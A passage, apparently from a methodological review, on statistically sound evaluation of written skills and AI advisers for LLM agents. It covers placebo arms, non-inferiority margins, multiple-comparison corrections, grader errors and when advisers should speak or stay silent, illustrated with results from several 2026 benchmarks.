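*SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used three irrelevant skills, matched in length to the real ones, as a placebo. On 1,979 tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 87% alone, 84% with the placebo and 83% with skills chosen by keyword search. The net loss was 57 tasks with the placebo and 77 with the selected skills, so about three quarters of the harm occurred even when the content was irrelevant. Without the placebo, bad advice in the skills would have seemed the natural explanation. Rewriting the advice would probably have achieved little, but loading fewer skills might have helped.

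A placebo isn't always inert, because an agent may try to follow irrelevant instructions. Using several different placebos would show how much the result depends on the one chosen. A developer who is only deciding whether to switch the assistance on doesn't need a placebo, since users will get the content and the extra text together. But a placebo matters for explaining a result, including a good one. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found large average benefits from skills, but acknowledge that they still need length-matched controls to tell which parts of a skill are responsible.

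### Showing that assistance does no harm

Developers often want to show that a change is safe, for example that a shorter and cheaper prompt works as well as a long one. The evaluator should use a non-inferiority test, which means choosing the largest acceptable loss in advance and checking that the confidence interval excludes any larger loss. A p-value above 0.05 isn't enough to show that the change is safe, because a small evaluation can miss even serious harm.

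In the 200-task example, the interval runs from about −1.5 to +9.5 points, so the assistance would pass with a margin of two points but fail with a margin of one. An evaluator who picked the margin after seeing the interval could always get the result they wanted.

The margin should be based on the cost of a failure. If a shorter prompt saves 10p per task and each failed task costs £5, the saving offsets a fall of two percentage points in the success rate. A larger margin would allow changes that lose money.

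*Closing the Social-Semantic Gap* (2026) reports both kinds of test for a method of shortening prompts. An AI judge scored replies to the original prompts 13.84 out of 15 on average and replies to the shortened prompts 13.50. The difference was not significant (p = 0.21), but that result alone would not rule out a larger loss. The non-inferiority test, with a margin of one point set beforehand, gave p = 0.010, which is good evidence that the loss is less than one point on that judge's scale.

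*Stateful CARS* (2026), a study of agents that must obey fixed policies, used too few tasks to settle most of its comparisons. It had 15 tasks and set a margin of 0.10 on its agents' reward. Four of its six comparisons failed because their confidence intervals were too wide, which the paper rightly describes as a lack of data, not evidence of harm. Two comparisons with the same model setup gave changes of −0.133 and +0.133. The study treats its 90 pairs of runs as 15 groups, one per task, because the six attempts at each task are not independent.

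*Reproducible Evaluation as the Substrate for Safe Prompt Compression in Production Agents* (2026) describes a simpler rule, used for a merchant customer-service agent that has ten skills. Its "no-harm gate" rejects a new prompt if the average score on any one skill falls by more than 0.02. Checking each skill separately is sensible, because a gain on one can't offset a loss on another. But the rule doesn't account for chance. With 20 pass-or-fail tasks per skill, one extra failure would lower the average by 0.05 and trigger a rejection.

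### Correcting for many comparisons

The more comparisons an evaluator makes, the more likely one of them is to look significant by luck. If 18 forms of assistance all did nothing and the tests were independent, there would be a 60% chance that at least one had a p-value below 0.05.

Tank and Nama made 18 comparisons between agents with and without skills, and five had p-values below 0.05. Only three remained significant after the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons (0.05/18 = 0.0028). All three used the same agent on the same benchmark, so they shared a single baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, all three forms of assistance would look better than they are, and the correction doesn't account for this. However, the improvements were 11 or 12 points, which is probably too much to be explained by chance in one run.

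The Bonferroni correction is too strict for an evaluator who tests hundreds of tasks separately, because it would miss most of the real changes. Xu and Wu instead controlled the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among flagged results, at 5%.

Any correction that reduces false alarms also makes real harm harder to detect. That tradeoff is reasonable for a published claim that a product works. In a search for harm, it seems better to treat the uncorrected results as leads, rerun the flagged tasks with and without assistance, and apply the correction to the new results.

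### Counting cost and time

Assistance can also do harm without changing whether the agent passes. Dong and colleagues found 182 pairs of runs in which both attempts passed, but the run with the skill used more tokens and more time, and at least one of the two more than doubled. They called these cases "efficiency regressions". A test that recorded only passes and failures would have shown no difference between the runs in each pair.

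Requiring both measures to rise excludes cases where an agent trades one for the other, such as by using more tokens to finish sooner. But counting expensive cases has the same weakness as counting regressions, because cost also varies by chance and the count leaves out tasks that became cheaper. Evaluators should report the change in cost over all tasks, including those the agent failed, since failed attempts cost money too.

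Cost also affects which baseline is fair. If assistance makes each task five times as expensive, it should be compared with giving the unassisted agent five attempts. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, the DeepSWE-preview agent that averaged 34.4% passed 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts. Getting the full benefit of those extra attempts would require a reliable way to pick out the successful one, such as a good set of software tests. If that is available, assistance at that price would have to add more than 18 points to be the better purchase.

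## Tasks that agents fail only after being given written skills

Anyone can publish an untested skill. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that one directory tracked more than 1.55 million skills by September 2026. At the start of a task, an agent usually sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill. If a skill looks relevant, the agent loads its full instructions into context. A skill can therefore mislead an agent through its instructions, and perhaps through its description alone.

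### Two benchmarks with very different averages

SkillsBench has 87 tasks in eight fields, ranging from natural science to office work, and each task comes with skills that its contributors chose. Li and colleagues tested 18 set-ups, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its context. Every set-up attempted each task three times without skills and three times with them. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with them. All 18 set-ups improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points, and the average rose in all eight fields.

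In one task, agents use flow records to identify river stations at risk of flooding. Without skills, they improvised statistical methods and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that names the probability distribution the US Geological Survey uses for this purpose, they passed 68.5% of the time.

The pass rate fell on 13 of the 87 tasks, but only slightly. Each task had 54 attempts in each arm, so the largest fall, 7.4 points, is four fewer passes, which could easily be chance. However, each rate is an average over 18 set-ups, so the skills could have seriously harmed one or two of them without lowering the average much.

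SWE-Skills-Bench is much less encouraging. Han and colleagues took 98 public skills for software engineering, had a model write ten tasks for each, and ran every task with and without the skill in four set-ups. Over 3,920 pairs of runs, the finished work passed an average of 76.6% of automatic checks without the skill and 76.9% with it. They found no detectable effect for 92 of the skills, a benefit for four and harm for two.

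Some of those six results may also be due to chance. Each skill had its own significance test at the 5% level, so 98 skills with no effect could produce about five significant results by chance. Two of the six are harder to attribute to chance. A skill for a library that manages program settings raised the score by 17.7 points and helped on nine of its ten tasks. All 40 runs with the skill used the library, compared with 20 of the 40 runs without it, and agents that didn't use the library often wrote a faulty substitute. A skill for running several operations at once in Python lowered the score by 17.0 points, with a loss of at least 16 points in every set-up.

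Ten tasks are too few to detect a moderate effect, so some of the 92 other skills may be useful. One of the 92, a skill for software testing, produced an average gain of 10.1 points.

### Why the averages differ

The choice of models doesn't explain the gap, since both benchmarks included GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.6. On SkillsBench they gained 11.5 and 20.6 points, while on SWE-Skills-Bench neither model's score changed by as much as one point in any set-up. The subject doesn't explain it either, since scores on SkillsBench's 16 software engineering tasks rose by 11.6 points.

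The choice of tasks probably matters most. Li and colleagues rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. They also took their skills from the top quarter by quality. The 16.6-point gain is therefore an estimate of what good skills add where agents need them. Han and colleagues started from the skills and wrote tasks to match, without requiring that the skill make a difference. Their agents passed three quarters of the checks unaided, and in a third of the pairs both runs passed every check. Han and colleagues also loaded the full skill at the start of every assisted run, so agents couldn't leave an unhelpful skill unopened.

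Sha and colleagues tested the role of missing knowledge directly. They built 260 small tasks that depended on invented rules, such as a made-up checksum, and wrote each rule only in an accompanying skill. Four models attempted samples of these tasks and solved none unaided, but 72% to 100% with the right skill. In a second test, with 18 questions about details recorded in real research skills, the same models answered none correctly without the skills and 61% to 78% with them.

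When a keyword search picked the skills for those 18 questions, the models again solved none. The right skills were in the library, but the search covered only titles and returned unrelated skills. The models in these tests gave a single reply and had no tools, so an agent that can search again might do better. Still, a skill seems to help a great deal when it contains information the model lacks and the model receives it.

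### The Regression Tax

Tank and Nama's *The Regression Tax* (July 2026) measured how many tasks agents fail only when given skills, as well as how many they pass only when given them. They tested three set-ups: MiniMax-M2.7 in the harness OpenCode, GPT-5.4-mini in Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code. Each attempted 486 tasks once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs. The tasks were 94 questions about US Treasury documents and 392 spreadsheet edits.

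| Benchmark | Comparisons with baseline | Gains | Regressions | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury questions | 846 | 122 | 81 | +41 |
| Spreadsheet edits | 3,528 | 431 | 243 | +188 |
| Both | 4,374 | 553 | 324 | +229 |

The regressions cancelled 59% of the gains. On average, the libraries raised the success rate by 5.2 percentage points, and without regressions they would have raised it by 12.6. The net effect was positive in all 18 conditions, but only three remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

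The gains may be larger than a user would see on new tasks. Tank and Nama had AI tools write the libraries, starting from the failures in an unassisted run of the same benchmark. The skills could therefore target the mistakes that would lower the benchmark score.

Counting regressions as well as gains can change how skill libraries rank. On the Treasury questions, the three libraries led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to solve 10, 11 and 12 tasks it had failed without them, and to fail 2, 4 and 7 it had solved. The first library had the best net effect, but would have ranked last if a developer had counted only newly solved tasks.

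### Three ways a skill might break a task

Tank and Nama compared the agents' steps with and without skills to work out why tasks regressed. They attribute 59 of the 81 regressions on Treasury questions to "grounding displacement", in which a skill's procedure leads the agent to the wrong table, year or definition. One question asks for the difference between US public-works spending in 1934 and in 1946. Without skills, the MiniMax agent found figures of 549 and 407 million dollars and correctly answered 142. With one of the skill libraries, it opened two skills and answered 542, because it subtracted correctly but used 949 as the figure for 1934.

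A skill may also do harm without being opened, which Tank and Nama call "skill-description osmosis". They attribute 14 of the Treasury regressions to this. In one, the task was to calculate a moving average of customs-duty rates around 1940, and the correct answer is 37.7%. The Sonnet agent answered 37.708% without skills but 38.757% with each of the three libraries installed, although it never opened a skill. The libraries' descriptions mention revised figures, and Tank and Nama think this wording pushed the agent towards a revised version of the data.

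Tank and Nama's remaining mechanism, "verification displacement", means that following a skill's procedure keeps the agent from making a check on its answer that it would otherwise have made. The evidence for it is thin, since only three Treasury regressions involve a missed check and all three also involve a wrong input. The clearest example is a question that asks for an absolute percentage change, which the agent answered with +4.815 without skills and −4.816 with them, but Tank and Nama classify that case under grounding displacement.

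### How many of the regressions are chance

Tank and Nama ran each task once per condition, so the 324 regressions include tasks whose results would have changed anyway. In the public-works case, the agent might have misread the number, since 549 and 949 differ by a single digit. One run with each library can't show whether the skill caused the error.

The customs case seems stronger because three separately written libraries produced the same wrong answer. But all three comparisons share one baseline run. Suppose the agent gets this question right one time in four, regardless of skills. The probability that it passes the baseline run and fails all three assisted runs is

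0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 11%.

With 94 questions, a few such patterns would be unsurprising. The identical wrong answers could also mean that the agent usually gets 38.757% and the baseline run was lucky. The match with the descriptions is weak evidence too, since skills written for Treasury documents would naturally mention revised figures. Running the baseline ten more times on this question would largely settle whether the first run was lucky.

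GPT-5.4-mini opened a skill on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks, yet there were 88 gains and 73 regressions across the three skill libraries. Most of these changes seem more likely to be due to chance than to the skill descriptions alone, because the two counts are so close.

Unopened skills seem to have helped in one case. The MiniMax agent opened skills on only 5% to 14% of spreadsheet tasks, but with one library it had 62 gains and 35 regressions, and 52 of the gains came on tasks where it opened no skill. A difference this large would rarely happen by chance in a single comparison, but it was not statistically significant after correcting for all 18 comparisons.

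The counts for each mechanism are also uncertain. One author assigned all the labels, and no second person checked them. For spreadsheets, the largest category was "other", with 95 of the 243 regressions.

### Grader errors that look like regressions

The grader mishandled valid formulas, which caused 32 of the spreadsheet regressions. Excluding these leaves 292 regressions across both benchmarks. The same fault affected many more tasks that were not counted as regressions. Tank and Nama used a full spreadsheet program to reopen 663 spreadsheets marked as failed in the assisted runs and found that 226 were correct.

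If the 32 false regressions are among those 226 tasks, the grader marked the other 194 as failures both with and without skills. Some of these could be gains that the grader missed. In others, the baseline's formula might also have been correct, in which case skills made no difference.

Tank and Nama corrected a faulty grader but regraded only the runs with skills. For GPT-5.4-mini, regrading raised the pass rates with skills from about 67% to between 78% and 79%. These rates can't be fairly compared with the baseline's 65.8%, which still comes from the faulty grader. An evaluator who corrects a grader has to apply the correction to every arm, or its effect will look like a benefit of the assistance.

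Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they had agents write their own skills before attempting SkillsBench. Pass rates were 8 to 12 points lower than without skills. In one case, an agent wrote in its skill that the measurements in a 3D scan were in millimetres, and the runs that followed the skill gave a mass that was off by a factor of a thousand. Ten days after the runs, the task's grader was changed to accept answers based on millimetres too, so this example no longer shows that a mistaken skill caused a failure. The overall drop is still too large for one task to explain.

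### When a relevant skill overrides the task

In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (August 2026), Dong and colleagues looked for the causes of these failures on earlier versions of SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 with the original skills and with similar public ones, and examined 125 failures in detail. The agent had applied a skill plainly unsuited to the task in only two of them. Usually the skill was relevant, but the agent got a required detail wrong or left it out.

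One task asked for net exports as a percentage of GDP, and the agent with the skill gave the plain ratio, so its answer was a hundred times too small. Another required several settings to be adjustable, including the choice of model. The skill's example covered all of them except the choice of model, which the agent also left out.

However, only 38 of the 125 failures are regressions in the sense used here, because only those are compared with a successful run without skills. In the other 87, the agent succeeded with a different skill and may well have failed with none. Dong and colleagues attribute 69% of all the failures to faults in carrying out the task's requirements, but their breakdown implies a share of 45% (17 of 38) among the regressions. In the other 21 regressions, the agent put its work in the wrong place, changed the software environment or misjudged whether the skill applied.

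Han and colleagues describe a clear case of a skill leading an agent to put its work in the wrong place. The task asked for four files in a folder named "ci". Without the skill, the agent put them there and passed all 16 checks. The skill contained a template for this kind of file, but the template's first line named a different folder. With the skill, the agent copied that folder name along with the rest of the template and failed 14 of the checks.

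Missing or misplaced files may be a common cause of these failures. In 118 of Han and colleagues' 3,920 pairs, the run with skills scored at least 50 points lower than the unassisted run, and in 39 of those 118 its files were missing or misplaced. Han and colleagues add that the unassisted runs in these pairs never had this problem, but that follows from how they picked the pairs, since an unassisted run with missing files could hardly have scored 50 points higher. The fair comparison is with the 122 pairs in which the unassisted run scored at least 50 points lower. If about a third of those unassisted runs also had missing files, the skills would not be to blame for the problem.

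Skills can also make an agent waste effort on tasks it passes. Dong and colleagues counted 182 runs as efficiency regressions. The most common cause was excessive testing and checking, with 67 cases, while the length of the skill's own text accounted for 43. Tank and Nama, however, advise that skills should contain more checks. A single check of the finished output, such as recalculating a formula, would probably follow that advice without wasting much effort, unlike a long checklist that the agent repeats after every change.

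### The same skill in different set-ups

A skill that helps one agent may hurt another. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, 2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks in October with three models in each of three harnesses. Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations of model and harness, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. But on 32 of the 87 tasks, the same skills raised the pass rate in some combinations and lowered it in others.

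That figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each set-up attempted a task only three times per condition, and one extra pass or failure counted as a change. If skills had no effect and every set-up had an even chance of passing a task on any attempt, at least one of the nine would still seem to gain and another to lose about 95% of the time. The 32 tasks therefore probably include many that skills didn't affect.

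An exam-scheduling task is a better example. Its skills recommend integer programming, an exact method for finding the best schedule, although the task also allows simpler approximate methods. Without skills, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Codex passed all three attempts, one of them with an approximate method. With the skills, it ran out of time on all three, and in one of these runs it spent its time debugging the exact method. GPT-5.5 passed all three attempts with the same harness and skills. In one of them its exact method also failed, but it switched to an approximate one. This task also had one of the two largest falls in Li and colleagues' results.

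Cheng and colleagues told only the agents in the assisted arm to consult and use the skills. An agent given that instruction may persist with a bad method it would otherwise abandon. Their results therefore combine the effect of the skills with the effect of being told to use them.

In ordinary use, an agent also has to pick the right skill from those its owner has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) proposes a way to measure how well agents do this. It gives agents the same prompt under three conditions: with no skills, with skills picked by a person, and with an installed library from which the agent chooses. The difference between the last two conditions measures how much worse agents perform when they have to find the right skill themselves. The design also tests agents with memory on and off, because an agent that remembers an earlier success may no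 longer need the skill. When it was published, the benchmark had only four tasks and no results.

### The arms a skill evaluation needs

Comparing runs without skills to runs with full skills can show whether a library helps overall, but finding out why requires more experimental arms. Tank and Nama recommend an arm in which the agent sees the skills' descriptions but can't open them. Irrelevant skills, which Sha and colleagues used, provide a placebo, and repeating the baseline measures how much results vary by chance.

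| Arm | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| No skills, run a second time | No skills, first run | Chance |
| Descriptions only | No skills | The effect of skills the agent never opens |
| Full skills | Descriptions only | The effect of the instructions inside |
| Irrelevant skills of the same length | Full skills | The effect of relevant content |

A placebo of irrelevant skills is worth including even when skills seem harmless. In Sha and colleagues' tests on ordinary programming tasks, GPT-5-mini had a net loss of nine tasks out of 499 with skills retrieved by keyword search and seven with irrelevant skills. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a net loss of four tasks out of 500 with the retrieved skills and none with the irrelevant ones. These differences could all be due to chance, but the tests showed no sign that the content of the retrieved skills helped either model.

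In the descriptions-only arm, an agent that tries to open a skill and gets an error may waste time on it, so the evaluator should leave out any mention of further instructions and record every attempt to open a skill.

Studies with these controls need not require more runs than studies without them. Tank and Nama could have used the same 5,832 runs to test one library in each set-up, with two baseline runs and a descriptions-only arm. Adding a placebo would have taken another 1,458 runs.

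## Scoring an AI adviser that can speak or stay silent

An agent's owner installs its skills before a task begins, but an adviser can wait to see how the task is going. In the systems described here, one model, the agent, does the work while a second, the adviser, watches and may send it advice. The adviser abstains when it sends nothing, and its abstention is scored by what the agent then achieves alone.

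### Crediting each silence

Scoring an adviser that can stay silent requires three arms, one where it never speaks, one where it speaks at every opportunity, and one where it chooses when to speak. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an agent passes 120 of 200 tasks alone and that constant advice produces 20 gains and 12 regressions. Suppose also that when the adviser chooses when to speak, it keeps 14 of the gains and causes only three of the regressions.

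| Adviser | Gains | Regressions | Net effect | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| Always speaks | 20 | 12 | +8 | 128 |
| Chooses when to speak | 14 | 3 | +11 | 131 |
| Perfect | 20 | 0 | +20 | 140 |

The evaluator credits the adviser's silence with the regressions it avoided and charges it with the gains it missed:

value of silence = regressions avoided − gains missed = 9 − 6 = +3.

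This equals the difference between choosing when to speak and always speaking (11 − 8). The figure can mislead if the evaluator reports it alone. If constant advice produced 12 gains and 20 regressions, an adviser that never spoke would score +8 despite being useless. The evaluator therefore has to report the net effect, which would be zero in this case, alongside the score.

An adviser that speaks at random is a useful baseline. If it spoke on 70% of tasks, it would keep about 70% of the gains and cause about 70% of the regressions, for a net improvement of 5.6 tasks. The adviser in the table also keeps 70% of the gains but causes only 25% of the regressions, so its choice of tasks adds about five passes over the random baseline.

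Real advisers can speak several times during a task, so a task that fails both with constant advice and with none might succeed with a single well-timed message. The evaluator then can't attribute every result to a particular silence, but can still compare the total passes in the three arms. To score advice at one moment, the evaluator can save the agent's state, continue from it several times with the advice and several times without, and compare the success rates. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, tried using the difference between these rates as a reward for training an adviser. A trial on 20 questions didn't settle whether this worked better than rewarding the agent's final success, and they kept the simpler final-success reward, which needs fewer runs.

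Comparing tasks where an adviser spoke with tasks where it stayed silent doesn't show whether its advice helped. An adviser that speaks when the agent is in trouble will seem to cause failures even if all its advice is good.

The score of a perfect adviser, one that picks the best recorded result for each question, is usually too high because some of the gains happened by chance. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) ran a small model on database questions with each of nine strategies, one of which added no advice. Picking the best result for each question would have raised accuracy by 20.1 percentage points. When Koyluoglu reran the winning strategies, accuracy rose by only 11.3 points, so almost half of the apparent room for improvement was due to chance.

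### An accurate critic that made agents worse

A natural rule for an adviser is to speak only when the agent seems likely to fail. Vasudev and colleagues, whose break-even formula appeared earlier, tested this rule in February 2026. They trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent would fail a task, based on the agent's steps. When the predicted probability of failure passed 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. It could intervene up to three times per task.

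The critic had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.94. This is the probability that the critic gives a higher risk to a random step from a failed run than to a random step from a successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Vasudev and colleagues tried four versions, combining either warning or undoing with either adjusted or unadjusted probabilities. The table compares each agent's results alone with its results under the version that worked best for it. GAIA is a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.

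| Agent | HotPotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% → 54.7% | 18.9% → 14.5% | 5.8% → 8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 70.3% | 34.4% → 31.1% | 14.7% → 15.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 38.5% | 46.7% → 16.7% | 16.1% → 16.6% |

MiniMax-M2.1 lost about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The GAIA drop over three runs is far too large to be chance, even with only 30 tasks.

Better prediction would not have made the critic very useful. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that a critic with perfect foresight, intervening only on tasks the agent would otherwise fail, would have raised MiniMax-M2.1's HotPotQA score by 4 points. The real critic lowered the score by about 26 points, so it must have turned nearly half of the agent's passes into failures, a loss of about 30 points. At those rates, the critic would help only if the agent alone failed about four in five questions, and it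 failed 36%. With Qwen3-8B, the score was 57% without intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with equally frequent interventions at random moments under the same setting.

Vasudev and colleagues trace every regression on HotPotQA to the start of the task, on questions that the agent alone would have answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the right answer, Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered more interventions, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. The share of HotPotQA questions that MiniMax-M2.1 left unanswered rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it.

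An AUROC of 0.94 is weak evidence of how well the critic judges those first steps. Vasudev and colleagues measured it on 1,372 steps from only 21 tasks, and failure is presumably easier to recognise in a run that has already gone wrong than in one that has just begun. AUROC also doesn't measure how often the critic will speak. In one run of 100 questions, it stepped in at least three times on 78 of them. Qwen3-8B alone failed only 42 of the 100, so at least 36 of those 78 questions needed no help.

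ALFWorld was different because the agents passed few tasks without the critic, so there were few passes for it to disrupt. The 50-task pilot described earlier correctly predicted that the critic would help there, even though its disruption rate was based on only about 16 baseline passes. The pilot's rates imply a gain of 4.7 points from undoing actions, but the gain in the full test was only 1.1 or 2.1 points, depending on the version.

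The best result, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen3-8B, has a p-value of 0.014 in a one-sided test for improvement. If that value is uncorrected, correcting for the four versions tested would raise it to about 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as an indication of the effect's direction, not a precise estimate of its size.

### Good ranking and needless checks

An adviser can also waste money without changing how many tasks the agent passes. In *Good Judgment, Bad Advice*, Vats (2026) tested whether a cheap model, Jev 1.13, could make a Claude Sonnet 5.5 agent cheaper to run. Jev chooses from a fixed list of options and gives a probability for each. The agent worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks done by typing commands into a computer.

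The system consulted Jev when the agent kept failing, stopped making progress, had taken another ten steps or asked to finish. Jev could let the agent continue, abandon the task or send one of three fixed instructions, which were to gather more facts, to try another approach or to check its work before finishing.

Vats ran 21 tasks three times in each of five arms, for 315 trials. One arm used simple rules in place of Jev, and another used Claude Haiku 5.5, a small LLM. A placebo arm chose at random at the same kinds of moments, with each choice as likely as it had been for Jev in earlier trials.

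| Controller | Pass rate | Cost compared with no controller | Requests to check work, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – | 0 |
| Random choices | 71.4% | −2% | 0.33 |
| Jev | 73.0% | +19% | 0.51 |
| Fixed rules | 73.0% | +24% | 0.92 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.2% | +47% | 1.30 |

Jev raised the cost by 19% (95% confidence interval 2% to 36%) and left the pass rate unchanged. Jev's own fees were about 0.1% of the spending. The rest of the increase came from the agent, which took an average of 16.0 steps per attempt instead of 13.3. Random advice didn't raise the cost, so interruptions alone don't seem to explain the increase. But the random advice included fewer requests for checks than Jev's did, so some of the difference between them may come from how often each one interrupted the agent.

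Jev was fairly good at telling finished work from unfinished work. Vats collected 53 requests to finish from the runs without a controller and asked Jev about each one without acting on its answer. Jev's AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.60 for Claude Haiku 5.5. But Jev was poorly calibrated, giving an average probability of 50% that the work was complete when 87% of the runs passed.

| Jev's probability that the work was complete | Requests | Runs that passed |
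|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 24 | 23 (96%) |
| Below 50% | 29 | 23 (79%) |

The ranking is informative, since runs with lower probabilities failed more often. But Jev requested a check on all 29 runs in the lower group, and 23 of them were already right. By the break-even formula, these checks would raise the pass rate only if they fixed failing runs at nearly four times the rate at which they broke passing ones. Even if they broke none, the agent would still run 23 unnecessary checks to reach six failures.

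Recalibration would keep the ranking but raise the lower group's probability to about 79%. A controller that requested a check only below 50% would then almost never request one. That would remove most of the burden of the checks but wouldn't fix any of the failures.

No controller ever abandoned a hopeless task, although doing so could have saved money. One task, running the game *Doom* on a simulated processor, failed in all 15 attempts, and every attempt continued until it reached a time or spending limit.

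The study gives much weaker evidence about pass rates than about cost. The 95% confidence interval for Jev's effect on the pass rate runs from −11.1 to +12.7 points, so Jev could have done serious harm or considerable good. Vats had set 10 points as the largest acceptable loss. The one-sided lower bound was −9.5, which narrowly passes, but Vats sensibly declines to call this proof that Jev does no harm.

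Most of the 21 tasks couldn't reveal a difference between the arms, because the agent nearly always passed the 14 easy ones and nearly always failed the four hard ones. The agent passed 46 of 63 attempts both with Jev and without a controller, but the results differed on three tasks. With Jev, it passed all three attempts at installing Windows 3.11, which it had failed every time alone. It passed two fewer attempts on a second task and one fewer on a third. When two arms make three attempts each and pass three in total, all three passes will fall in the same arm one time in ten by chance, so a split like that isn't surprising among 21 tasks.

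### Learning when to speak

Several groups have trained systems to decide when an adviser should speak. *Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) pairs Gemini 3 Flash, which does the work, with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger and more expensive model that gives advice. A separate program, ARIA, decides whether to consult Pro before each step, when progress stalls and before Flash delivers its work.

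ARIA sorts each situation into one of 24 types. These depend on how far the task has progressed, whether the latest output shows an error and whether the agent has already had advice. In training, ARIA earned

success − price × number of consultations,

where success is 1 or 0. It therefore learned to consult only where advice would raise the chance of success by more than its price. The price works like the error penalty L for answers, since a higher one leads to more silence. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised it fivefold, consultations on the SWE-bench software tasks fell from 2.8 to 1.6 per task and the success rate fell from 48.0% to 29.3%.

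The table gives success rates over three runs. τ²-bench simulates customer service.

| Condition | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never consult | 18.0% | 21.3% | 72.5% |
| Consult at random | 28.0% | 30.7% | 85.8% |
| Always consult, up to four times | 34.0% | 35.3% | 87.5% |
| ARIA, up to four times | 48.0% | 34.7% | 93.3% |
| Stronger model does the task | 62.0% | 51.3% | 98.3% |

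Compared with always consulting, staying silent at times raised ARIA's score by 14.0 points on SWE-bench and 5.8 on τ²-bench, and lowered it by 0.6 on Terminal-Bench. ARIA's timing clearly mattered on SWE-bench, where random consultation used nearly as much advice (2.5 consultations per task) but scored 20 points lower.

But the always-consult arm was at a disadvantage because it used up its four consultations early, while ARIA saved more than half of its SWE-bench consultations for just before delivery. When Sowietzki and colleagues raised the limit to ten, always consulting solved about 54.7% of the SWE-bench tasks. ARIA scored about 7 points lower than that but cost about a fifth less. On τ²-bench, the higher limit lowered the success rate. An always-advise arm should be free to speak at every opportunity. Otherwise, the evaluator will credit silence with gains that come from making better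 use of a limited number of consultations.

An adviser that speaks too little can do as much harm as one that speaks too much. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When and How to Intervene*, trained a small adviser called HiSentinel to inspect each action before a coding agent carries it out. It can allow the action, send it back with a correction or pause for a person. HiSentinel learned which actions deserved an intervention from a larger model that could see how each run continued.

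With HiSentinel, an agent built on Qwen3-Coder solved 22 of 50 software tasks, up from 15, with eight gains and one regression. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.04. A rival adviser that commented every five steps produced one gain and six regressions. Zhao and colleagues also judged each intervention separately, without looking at the final result:

| Adviser | Interventions | Beneficial | Gains | Regressions |
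|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSentinel | 242 | 109 | 8 | 1 |
| Rival adviser | 284 | 3 | 1 | 6 |

Two other versions of HiSentinel raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors, and the agent solved only 17 and 18 tasks with them. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a missed error does more harm than a false alarm, since an agent can sometimes ignore a false alarm. The evidence for this is weak, though the conclusion is plausible for an agent that fails 70% of its tasks on its own. In another test, they changed only how HiSentinel stored its calculations between steps. This altered 13 of 896 decisions that should have been identical, and the agent solved 18 tasks instead of 22. Since a change this small can shift the result by four tasks, chance may also account for part of HiSentinel's advantage.

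Training can also correct an adviser's silences. In *AdviSD*, Agrawal, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a small adviser the option to send no advice. When a run went badly, a reviewing model marked the moments where the adviser should have acted differently, including silences where it should have spoken. Removing the extra training on those silences lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Each drop was about as large as the variation between training runs, but scores fell in all four test settings.

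Agents often ignore advice, and ignored advice costs more than silence without changing the result. Sowietzki and colleagues found that it was the main cause of 58% of ARIA's remaining failures on SWE-bench. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) describes an adviser that predicts the consequences of an agent's next action. Most of its messages didn't change what the agent did. Those that did mainly predicted a failure or a lack of progress, and passing on only those warnings kept most of the benefit at a much lower cost. Evaluators should therefore record both whether the task succeeded and whether each message changed the agent's next action.

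### When the advice itself lowers the score

Bad advice doesn't help even when it is well timed, and a capable model is not always a good adviser. The table shows cases in which advice lowered an agent's success rate. MuSiQue and DeepDive test research across several sources, and τ³-bench is a newer version of τ²-bench.

| Adviser | Agent | Test | Alone | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Same model | τ²-bench, telecom | 91.5% | 83.6% |
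| Kimi K3 | Same model | MuSiQue | 38.6% | 30.2% |
| Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-27B | τ³-bench, airline | 74.4% | 62.5% |
| Trained 4B adviser | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepDive | 48.8% | 44.5% |

The Gemini result comes from Agrawal and colleagues, and the others come from Polezhaev and colleagues. The fall on DeepDive could be due to chance, since the test had only 64 questions. The same adviser can also help an agent on some tasks and hurt it on others. Kimi K3's advice lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on airline tasks but raised it from 50.3% to 59.7% on retail tasks.

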